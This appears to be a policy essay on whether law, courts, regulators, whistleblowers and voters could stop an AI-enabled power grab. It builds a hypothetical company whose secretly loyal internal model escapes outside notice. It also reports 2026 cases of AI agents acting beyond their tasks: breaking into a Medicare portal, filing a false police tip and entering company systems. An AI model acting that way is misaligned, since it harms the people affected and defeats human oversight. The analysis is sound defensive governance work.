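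Both orders would fit inside Tarn's five-month window. But Broadcom and Meta had imposed contract terms that rivals and customers could see and complain about, and the authorities could simply tell them to stop applying those terms. Officials would find it much harder to learn about a secret internal AI project or identify specific conduct to prohibit.

The EU's Digital Markets Act is an advance safeguard. It imposes duties and prohibitions on the largest online platforms, known as gatekeepers, without requiring the Commission to define a market or prove harm to competition each time. But the Act was proposed in December 2020, and its duties did not bind the first gatekeepers until March 2024, more than three years later. The Commission also still has to investigate breaches after they happen. It opened investigations into Apple and Meta in March 2024 and took 13 months to fine them, in April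 2025.

The Act also covers platforms, whereas the EU AI Act covers AI systems and models. A company normally becomes a gatekeeper if it is large enough and its service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A model that only ten people may use would fall far below these thresholds. The Commission can investigate services that don't meet them, but when it began examining Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services in November 2025, it expected to need about a year. A newly designated gatekeeper then has six months to comply.

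### Antitrust action against AI companies

The Google search order already applies to a frontier AI developer. It bars Google from signing exclusive contracts to distribute certain AI products, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*. Generative AI companies that plan to compete with search engines can also qualify to receive Google's data. The Department of Justice argues in its appeal that these companies threaten Google's dominance, and that the chance for competition may pass if Google can keep using monopoly profits to hold them back. But the order concerns search, and Google can still decide who may use its most capable AI.

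The FTC has also examined the cloud companies that finance AI developers. In January 2024 it began a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. A year later, its staff reported that the cloud companies had gained rights such as a share of revenue and, in some cases, a degree of control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on their partners' cloud services. The study led to no charges. In November 2024 journalists reported that the FTC had opened a broad investigation of Microsoft, including its cloud and AI businesses.

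Some AI companies want an antitrust exemption, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls a ruse.

### Power without market power

Even if courts could decide a monopoly case in a week, antitrust might still miss an AI-enabled power grab, because it deals with a company's power over customers and competitors. In the Meta ruling, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explains that the government must prove that a company has monopoly power, meaning that it could profitably charge much more than it could in a competitive market. The government must also prove that the company gained or kept that power by some means other than outcompeting its rivals. The usual evidence of monopoly power is a dominant share of a market that others cannot easily enter.

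Tarn may have neither. It has stopped selling its best model, so that model has no price, customers or market share. Its older products may be losing ground to competitors, which would make the company look weaker just as its internal AI was pulling ahead. If it built that AI through better research, antitrust law would allow the resulting advantage.

A lawyer might argue that Tarn broke the law by withdrawing the model. American courts have occasionally held a monopolist liable for ending a profitable arrangement with a rival, but the Supreme Court has described the leading case as close to the limit of what the law covers. The argument would fail against a company that had never sold the model. If Tarn sold only to ministries and the armed forces, it could install secret loyalties in their systems even with a modest share of the AI market.

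Antitrust officials would have more evidence if the company used its internal AI to take over other industries. If it designed drugs or ran investment funds so well that competitors disappeared, officials could measure its market shares. They could also investigate exclusive contracts for chips or electricity. But a group that wanted political power could avoid taking over industries or signing such contracts.

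The Department of Justice is also part of the executive branch, so a president who was working with the leading project could tell it to drop a case. States and private companies could still sue, as dozens of states and territories did in the Google search case, but their suits would go through the same slow courts.

### The best case for antitrust

Antitrust could help most in a slow takeoff in which several companies sell their best models and none is far ahead. Officials could then block mergers between the leaders and stop any of them from using exclusive contracts to keep chips, cloud computing or customers from rivals. That might keep several projects close enough in capability to check one another. Ordinary concerns about competition would be reason enough to act, so no one would need to foresee a coup.

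Antitrust cases have succeeded on this timescale before. The telephone company AT&T agreed to break itself up after eight years of litigation. Microsoft kept its operating system but spent years under court-ordered restrictions while new competitors grew. When those restrictions expired, the Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) credited them with opening the market. The department was judging its own work, and Microsoft's rivals also benefited from the rise of the web and smartphones, so it is hard to tell how much the case contributed.

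Old cases can also shape later conduct. In its 2001 Microsoft ruling, the D.C. Circuit noted that companies learn from enforcement what the law allows, even when an order comes too late to repair the market, and that the threat of private lawsuits deters some companies. The judge in the Google search case relied heavily on that ruling. A precedent about exclusive AI contracts could likewise be a safeguard if courts set it before takeoff.

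The recent record on remedies is less encouraging. In September 2026 a second judge declined to break up Google, this time in the case over its advertising technology, more than three and a half years after the government sued. Vaheesan (2026), who works for an institute that filed briefs supporting the government, complains in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* that both judges found Google had broken the law and then let it keep the tools it uses against competitors. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

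A slow takeoff would therefore help antitrust mainly if officials started early. In Tarn's ten-year takeoff, an investigation that opened in the first month and took as long as the Google search case would lead to a binding remedy around the end of year 7, a year before enforcement became impossible. Officials would have to open it more than three years before the journalist's report, based on what Tarn was doing in public.

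## How long legislation, regulators and courts take

Legislators can act where antitrust law does not apply. For instance, they could restrict a model that Tarn has never sold, without anyone having to prove a monopoly. Passing such a law and putting it into effect normally takes one to several years, but Congress and the Supreme Court have acted within weeks when they had to.

### The ordinary pace of AI laws

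Legislators first have to agree on the text of a new law, and companies and regulators then usually get time to prepare before its requirements take effect.

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, so lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Those rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until a year later. Most of the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026. But the technical standards companies needed were late, and in July 2026 an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The EU took about eight months to pass the amendment and more than three years to pass the Act itself.

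California moved faster. In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The legislature passed it in August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025 and added its main safety rules in July, after the experts had reported. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

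New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, about three months after its sponsors introduced it. Governor Kathy Hochul then spent six months negotiating changes before signing it.

| Law | Proposed | Became law | Duties begin | Time to pass | Further wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | April 2021 | August 2024 | August 2025 | 39 months | 12 months |
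| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | April 2021 | August 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 39 months | 40 to 48 months |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | – | – |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 9 months | 3 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 9 months | 12 months |

Suppose a legislature started work on the day the journalist exposed Tarn's internal AI. If it moved as fast as SB 53 did, it would have a binding law in a year, about seven months too late in the one-year takeoff but with three years to spare in the ten-year one. If it moved at the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, it would narrowly miss the deadline even in the ten-year takeoff.

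The state laws also require much less than a law against power grabs would have to. Publishing a safety plan does not stop a chief executive from reserving the best model for ten colleagues. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory description of how it handles risk, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends transparency as the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with changes in AI.

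### Federal proposals in December 2026

The United States has no federal law of this kind. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act, which would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years. The head of a safety group praised the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but opposed the suspension (Roll Call, 2026). The two representatives then sponsored the first version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill was before the House by late July, when Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

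In mid-September Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that the Senate had no timetable for voting on its own AI bills.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

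| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats) and Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Status | Revised bill, not passed | New bill, not passed | Discussion draft |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
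| Main requirement | Evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards, with tests before internal or external deployment |

The difference in the last row matters most for a case like Tarn's. A company that never releases its best model may never need the approval that the MONITOR Act would require. The SAFE AI Act covers internal deployment, so evaluators would at least know that the model existed. The Act would also let the regulator limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

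The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published its text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the bill became law, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Even if the new Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in its first month, most of the measures would not take effect until about July 2028. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every three to seven months, it would grow between sixfold and 64-fold during the 18-month delay.

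### Why regulators need time to prepare

Congress could shorten the 18 months by passing a law, but a law alone would not create a competent regulator. Bullock argues that nobody can realistically build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months, so the federal government should start building it before it knows exactly what it will need to regulate.

Illinois has passed a law requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers, who will choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock expects auditors to compete by going easy on their customers unless a regulator licenses them, sets minimum standards and deals with conflicts of interest. The Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write such rules. Federal agencies can write them if Congress authorises it, but they usually have to publish a proposal and consider public comments first.

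California's law has been in force since January, and the state is still working out how to apply it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) treats California's choices at this stage as important for other governments too. Detecting a secret loyalty in a model would be much harder for a regulator than checking whether a company has published a document.

### Congress in a hurry

Congress can pass a major law in under two weeks. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September 2008, and on 20 September the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets. The House of Representatives rejected an expanded version on 29 September, and share prices plunged. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October. The House passed it on 3 October, and President George W. Bush signed it the same day, 13 days after the Treasury's proposal. The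 government bought its first stakes in banks on 28 October.

Congress acted even faster during the Covid-19 pandemic. President Donald Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. Senate Republicans introduced the CARES Act, a rescue package of about $2 trillion, on 19 March. The Senate passed it 96–0 on 25 March, and Trump signed it on 27 March. Small businesses could apply for its emergency loans a week later.

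Preparation helped in both cases. Treasury officials had sketched a bank rescue in April 2008, in a memo known as "Break the Glass". The small-business loans of 2020 went through ordinary banks and built on an existing government lending programme. Congress was mainly sending money through channels that already worked. A law that sent inspectors into AI companies would need people who could recognise a dangerous model, and finding or training them would take longer than a week.

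### Courts in a hurry

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order on the day someone asks for one. The order keeps things as they are until the court can hear the case properly. In federal courts, an order issued without hearing from the other side normally lasts up to 14 days. After a hearing, the judge can replace it with a preliminary injunction, which lasts longer.

In June 1971 *The New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret official history of the Vietnam War. The government sued on 15 June, and a judge ordered the newspaper to stop that day. The Supreme Court heard arguments on 26 June and ruled for the press on 30 June, 15 days after the government sued. Justice John Harlan, who dissented, complained that the Court had rushed.

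The Supreme Court has also stopped a president quickly. On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A trial judge ruled against him on 29 April. The Supreme Court agreed on 2 June, 55 days after the order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, and Truman gave the mills back that day.

The judges in both cases could decide the legal question without a long search for evidence, because everybody knew what Truman had ordered and what the newspaper had printed. In the steel case, they also knew that Congress had considered giving presidents this kind of power in 1947 and decided against it.

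In a recent dispute over AI, a court took 27 days to block a presidential directive. Anthropic had refused to drop its concerns that the military might use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. On 27 February 2026, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology (PPC Land, 2026), and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. Judge Rita Lin blocked both measures on 26 March but delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026).

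A senior Pentagon official responded that the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, and Anthropic had to challenge that designation in a different court. In April, that court refused to suspend it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* (2026).

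In August Lin ruled that the first designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Four weeks later the other court upheld the second designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Although Anthropic had won the first case within a month, the Pentagon still got much of what it wanted.

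### A takeoff inside one company

Going by dates alone, all these fast responses would fit inside Tarn's five-month window, so law is not always too slow for a fast takeoff. But Congress and the courts had advantages in those cases that they might lack if most of the takeoff happened inside one company.

The emergencies of 2008 and 2020 were easier to see than Tarn's lead would be. Anyone could watch bank shares fall in 2008, or schools and shops close in March 2020. Some representatives who voted against the bank rescue on a Monday supported it that Friday, after seeing from the market's reaction what failure might cost. No published statistic tracks how far Tarn's internal model is ahead of the models on sale. Legislators would have a journalist's report, which Tarn could deny, while daily life looked normal.

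Judges would have the same difficulty. To decide whether Tarn's AI secretly obeys its chief executive, a court would need internal records and expert tests of the model. Tarn holds most of that evidence and could dispute every request for it, so the case might take years, like the Google search litigation, rather than weeks, like the steel seizure case. In the meantime, a judge could still issue a restraining order to preserve the evidence and freeze Tarn's government contracts, if somebody first showed a plausible violation of law.

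That depends on having a suitable law. Tarn's decision to reserve its best model for ten colleagues is probably legal today. The bills now in Congress would help, because legislators could start from an existing text in an emergency, and some of the powers they need could already be law. But the wording of the bills matters. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that the emergency power would apply to models posing "a serious and immediate danger". The Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such a phrase leaves officials to decide under pressure what evidence is enough. A model that reliably does what Tarn's chief executive wants might look safe in tests designed to find AI that escapes human control. Legislators could instead write powers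 that take effect at a set threshold.

Finally, the losing sides obeyed, and outsiders could check that they had. The newspaper stopped printing the documents and Truman returned the mills. If a judge ordered Tarn to stop using its best model, Tarn's leaders could withdraw the model from the ministries but keep running it in their own data centres, and only someone with access to those data centres would know. The federal marshals who enforce court orders also belong to the executive branch, so a president who supported Tarn might not send them.

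Fast courts could even help the plotters. In 1971 the government got court orders that kept a newspaper from publishing leaked documents for two weeks before the government lost the case. Tarn could ask for a similar order against an employee who had left with internal documents. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement has weaker protection than a newspaper. Two weeks is about a tenth of the time available to stop Tarn in the one-year takeoff.

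Courts are therefore better placed to stop a president who seizes something by public order than a company that acts in private.

### Emergency powers and the executive

The fastest government action against an AI model so far required no new law or court ruling. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled the models for all users. The department relied on a 2018 export control law and had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Two weeks later the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the requirement for Mythos 5. The following week it lifted the controls on both models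 after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other conditions, according to DW.

This would easily be quick enough for a fast takeoff. It was quick partly because officials skipped the steps that normally restrain them. The head of the bureau that administers export controls told a House committee that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The department didn't publish the order or explain it at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) warns that without broader safety rules, the government may have no option except one-off private directives. Bullock is unsure whether the decision was wise, but thinks Congress should replace such improvised powers with ones designed for AI.

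The order also concentrated access to some of the most capable AI. It did not restrict Anthropic's American staff, and the government approved which outsiders regained access to Mythos 5. Officials may have had good security reasons for this, but in a power grab, a similar order could limit access to the strongest model to a company's inner circle and whoever the president favoured.

Emergency laws carry a similar risk. The Treasury's three-page bailout proposal of 2008 would have barred courts from reviewing how it spent the money. Within two weeks, Congress removed that clause and added an oversight panel and a special inspector general, so legislators in a hurry can still impose limits. But those limits left the executive wide discretion. In December the Senate blocked a rescue of the car industry, and eight days later President Bush announced loans to General Motors and Chrysler from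 the money Congress had approved for the financial system.

Other parliaments have given away far more power. Germany's parliament passed the Enabling Act in March 1933, 24 days after the Reichstag fire, and let Adolf Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. On 30 March 2020, three days after Trump signed the CARES Act, Hungary's parliament gave Viktor Orbán's government the power to rule by decree with no end date. It ended that power in June but passed another law that let the government declare a medical emergency and issue decrees again.

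The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order models halted, and the president can dismiss the secretary at any time. A president working with Tarn could have the secretary halt the models of Tarn's competitors and leave Tarn's running. But the competitors would know about the orders and could immediately ask a judge to suspend them. One of Anthropic's customers sued over the June letter by the end of that month.

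## How long it takes outsiders to find out and resist

The time outsiders take to respond includes the time they take to notice. In three incidents in 2026, AI companies took months to discover what their own models had done and tell the people affected. The shortest delay was under three months and the longest was more than six. People can resist much faster when they find out at once. South Koreans, for example, defeated their president's declaration of martial law in about six hours.

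### Detection delays in 2026

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The internal agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

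OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed the agency responsible for Australia's Medicare, at an address for public tip-offs. Staff there first dealt with the email the following afternoon and began checking the claim only after the weekend. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email and 92 days after the breach. Officials were furious about the delay, as Kobie reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026).

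On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and performing them on random web pages. It filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site, suggesting that it might know something about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The site had marked it as spam, so it never reached a detective. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several other cases and calls their real-world impact minimal.

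The longest delay, from January to August, involved a break-in during a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases in which Claude models had entered real companies' systems, but missed the January case. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

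| Incident | Happened | Company found it | Company told those affected | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 83 days |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October | 81 days |
| Break-in during a test (Anthropic) | January | August | By 9 September | 6 to 8 months |

In Tarn's one-year takeoff, the government had about five months to act. A 92-day delay would use up more than half of that.

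Deliberate misuse would probably take longer to discover than these accidents, which the companies eventually reported. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that OpenAI left the Medicare case off a list of incidents it published days after emailing the Australians. OpenAI also didn't notice that its agents had accessed the websites of two American government bodies until researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found out. Those agents had left traces on other people's computers, but a chief executive who used a model to plan a power grab might leave traces only on the company's own machines, and could order staff to delete them.

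Detection could also get faster. After missing the January case, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, which is more than any human team could read. But this kind of search only helps if whoever holds the logs wants to find the problem.

### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders normally learn what a model can do by using it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of the model's hacking ability. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The public was therefore about two months behind the selected organisations, and further behind Anthropic itself.

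At the tenfold yearly growth assumed earlier, a two-month gap amounts to a factor of about 1.5, or about 46 if progress is ten times faster. Anthropic had at least announced that Mythos Preview existed, but a company that said nothing could build up a gap of that size without outsiders knowing.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, gives a commercial reason why a company might keep its best model to itself, even if nobody there wants political power. A model that speeds up AI research may be worth more to its developer when used for that research than when sold as a product, and selling it would also help competitors.

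Progress inside the company could then accelerate without the signs outsiders usually see, because better software doesn't require new data centres or more electricity. Stix and colleagues give an example in which algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year. If an internal model raised that to nine times, the company would make a normal year's progress in six months. It would also want to use each new model for research as soon as possible, leaving less time to test it.

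Leaks could alert outsiders, since AI companies employ thousands of people who could notice that a model had become much more capable or that colleagues had lost access to it. But the risk of leaks also gives leaders a reason to restrict access. In a hypothetical scenario in the Apollo report, only an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted use of the next model. If AI already does most of the research, the company may no longer need the employees who would have leaked.

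*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes another difficulty for regulators. To demand information from a company, a regulator usually has to show that the law covers the company's model. That may depend on how much computing power the company used or what the model can do, which only the company knows. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by keeping inspectors at the plants.

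### What companies have to report

California and New York require developers to report serious incidents. So does the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. The reporting deadlines are short enough for a fast takeoff.

| Rule | What the developer reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
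| California SB 53 | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Every three months |
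| EU code of practice | Serious incidents | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

These deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they can't shorten the time before that. If California's 15 days had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it did, but the first 54 days of the delay would have stayed the same.

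The breach probably didn't count as a critical safety incident, though. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines the term mainly through death, injury and "catastrophic risk", which means a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. For the risk to count as catastrophic, the model must also have helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped its developer's or user's control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human supervision.

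The last condition excludes most of what a plotter would do. If Tarn's model hacked a ministry on its own initiative and caused $1 billion in damage, Tarn would have 15 days to report it. But the same attack would fall outside the definition if the chief executive ordered and supervised it, because a human would be in charge. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would give no warning of a president who used AI to gain control of agencies while staying within the letter of the law.

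A secret loyalty is a harder case. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception greatly increases catastrophic risk. If Tarn's model hid its loyalty from the company's engineers on the chief executive's orders, Tarn's lawyers could argue that the model had not deceived the developer.

The quarterly summaries are more promising, because they cover internal use before anything goes wrong. Officials could learn from them about a powerful model that Tarn had never sold. But Tarn would write the summaries itself, and it would not have to attach its test results or assess the risk of a coup. Neither state defines the "extensive" internal use that developers must review. Kwon and Casper also point out that a company can change an internal model daily, so a summary may describe a version the company no longer uses. In a fast takeoff, a company could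 develop several generations of models in the three months between summaries.

The European code goes somewhat further. Under the AI Act, serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, which might cover an executive who used AI to spy on opponents. But the report would still have to come from the company that executive leads. For a model that stays inside the company, European regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures. The company doesn't have to submit the detailed report on the model until it puts the model on the market.

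The public would learn even less, because California exempts incident reports, quarterly summaries and whistleblower reports from its public records law. Starting in January 2027, officials will once a year publish an anonymised summary of incidents.

At the federal level, AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. It recommends that each company hire an outside auditor, who would report to the company's board and not to any public authority, according to Görgen. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also plan a joint body to coordinate incident reporting. They compare it to the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, but *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) points out that a federal agency supervises that regulator, while nobody would supervise the AI companies' version. An auditor's report could still help if Tarn's directors opposed the chief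 executive and had the power to remove him or her.

### Whistleblowers

An employee can reveal deliberate misuse that no one else would report. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who disclose a danger, or from making them sign contracts that prevent such disclosures. It also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates on what they have done about each report.

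This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or managers and colleagues with the power to investigate, but the law doesn't mention journalists. The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety.

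An engineer who discovered that Tarn was training its model to obey the chief executive might fail both tests, because training models is not a safety job and secret obedience may not threaten 50 lives in a single incident. A broader California law protects employees who report other legal violations to the authorities, so the engineer would be safer reporting bribery or hacking. That law offers little protection for reporting that the best model is reserved for ten people, because this is probably legal.

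The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower rules to cover breaches of the AI Act. Those rules protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public interest is in imminent danger. They would help someone who found a breach at Tarn's European office, but they would help much less if the evidence were in California and concerned nothing the AI Act forbids.

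If a whistleblower talks to a reporter, outsiders could learn of Tarn's lead months earlier. But no law can ensure that someone comes forward by a given date, and the number of potential whistleblowers falls as AI takes over their jobs.

### Six hours in Seoul

South Korea shows how quickly people can resist once they know what is happening. President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law on live television at about 10:27 p.m. on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so at least 151 members had to get into the chamber before soldiers could stop them.

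By 11 p.m. police were blocking the Assembly's gates. The opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, livestreamed his journey there and asked citizens to meet him. Some legislators, including the speaker, climbed the fence. Soon afterwards, the army published a decree that banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and placed the media under military control.

The first helicopters carrying special forces landed just before midnight. Thousands of people had gathered outside, and some stood in front of military vehicles. At about 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where staff piled furniture against doors and sprayed the soldiers with fire extinguishers. At about 1 a.m. the 190 legislators in the chamber, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted unanimously to end martial law.

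Soldiers began to leave within minutes and were gone by about 2 a.m. Yoon did not announce that he would lift martial law until almost 4:30 a.m. The Assembly impeached him 11 days later, and the Constitutional Court removed him in April 2025.

In the timing test's terms, noticing took no time, because Yoon announced the attempt himself. Deciding took about two and a half hours, and putting the decision into effect took another three and a half.

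The vote depended on people who delayed the operation. A colonel responsible for flights over central Seoul refused to clear the helicopters because nobody would tell him what they were for. Army headquarters overruled him, but the soldiers lost about 40 minutes while legislators were still arriving. Another colonel told reinforcements to wait on the far side of a bridge. The special forces commander testified that Yoon had ordered him by telephone to break down the doors and drag legislators out. Yoon denied this, and the soldiers never did it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

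One success doesn't show that resistance usually works, and Yoon's plan was poor. Myanmar's generals were better prepared on 1 February 2021. They detained the country's elected leaders before dawn, hours before the new parliament was due to meet. Huge protests and strikes followed, but the generals kept power.

### Which of them AI could replace

The soldiers would be the easiest to replace. Yoon's forces had to keep only 40 of the 190 legislators out of the chamber to prevent a majority. A modest number of armed robots at the doors could have done that, if their developers had built them to obey the president and they did not hesitate in front of a crowd. Forethought similarly argues that a plotter doesn't need to automate the whole army.

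The colonel who withheld clearance would be even easier to replace, since the job consists of reading requests and approving or refusing them, which an AI system could do without robots. Militaries have good reasons to automate such work, and few people would see doing so as removing a safeguard against coups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar of Forethought warns that there may be no good way for AI systems to blow the whistle in place of the officials they replace.

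AI could also make resistance stronger. Robots that reliably refused illegal orders would all have refused at once, whereas South Korea relied on a few officers' reluctance. But the robots' developers would have had to settle a difficult legal question in advance, because robots instructed to obey lawful orders would have needed to distinguish them from unlawful ones before midnight on 3 December. The constitution allows a president to declare martial law in a war or comparable emergency, but not to shut down the Assembly.

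Nobody can replace the legislators, because only they can cast their votes, but a plotter could still keep them apart. In Seoul, Lee used his livestream to tell people where to go, and soldiers saw on television that the country was against them. If a company's AI ran the phone networks or filtered the news, the company could delay those messages or flood people's phones with convincing fakes, and even an hour of confusion would have mattered in Seoul.

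Citizens would lose some of their power too. A crowd can stop soldiers who don't want to hurt it. South Korea's largest militant union federation threatened to strike until President Yoon left office. Such a threat weakens as AI becomes able to do the union members' jobs.

Even a country with all these people in place would struggle against Tarn, because there would be no broadcast at 10:27 p.m. from which they could learn where to gather. If Tarn built its influence by supplying software to ministries, soldiers might never receive an order they could refuse.

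### Elections

Voters are slower because they can act only at times set by law. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. The winners of congressional elections take office about two months after the vote, and a new president about 11 weeks after.

In Tarn's one-year takeoff, a new Congress could take office in time only if the election fell in roughly the first three months of the five-month window. If the window opened at a random point in the electoral cycle, the chance of a new Congress taking office in time would be about one in eight, and the chance of a new president doing so would be about one in 20. The new officials would then have to pass a law or give an order, and get Tarn to obey it, in the time left. Plotters also know the election dates and could plan around them.

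Parliamentary systems can be quicker. A British prime minister can call an election that takes place about five weeks later, and legislators in many countries can remove a government with a vote of no confidence. South Korea has a presidential system, but it had to elect Yoon's successor within 60 days of his removal. Politicians must already know enough to act before they can use any of these procedures, so the procedures cannot make up for late detection.

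In the ten-year takeoff, the four-year window would include two regular House elections and one presidential election. Voters who had read the journalist's report could choose candidates who promised to restrain Tarn, if the elections were still fair by then.

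## Power grabs that take years

A slow takeoff gives courts, legislatures and voters more time to stop a power grab, but it also gives the people attempting it longer to weaken those institutions. A four-year takeoff would include two US House elections and a presidential election, but these are useful only if they are fair. People attempting a power grab may not have to break any law. As AI takes over more work, leaders depend less on the people who could once have refused to cooperate.

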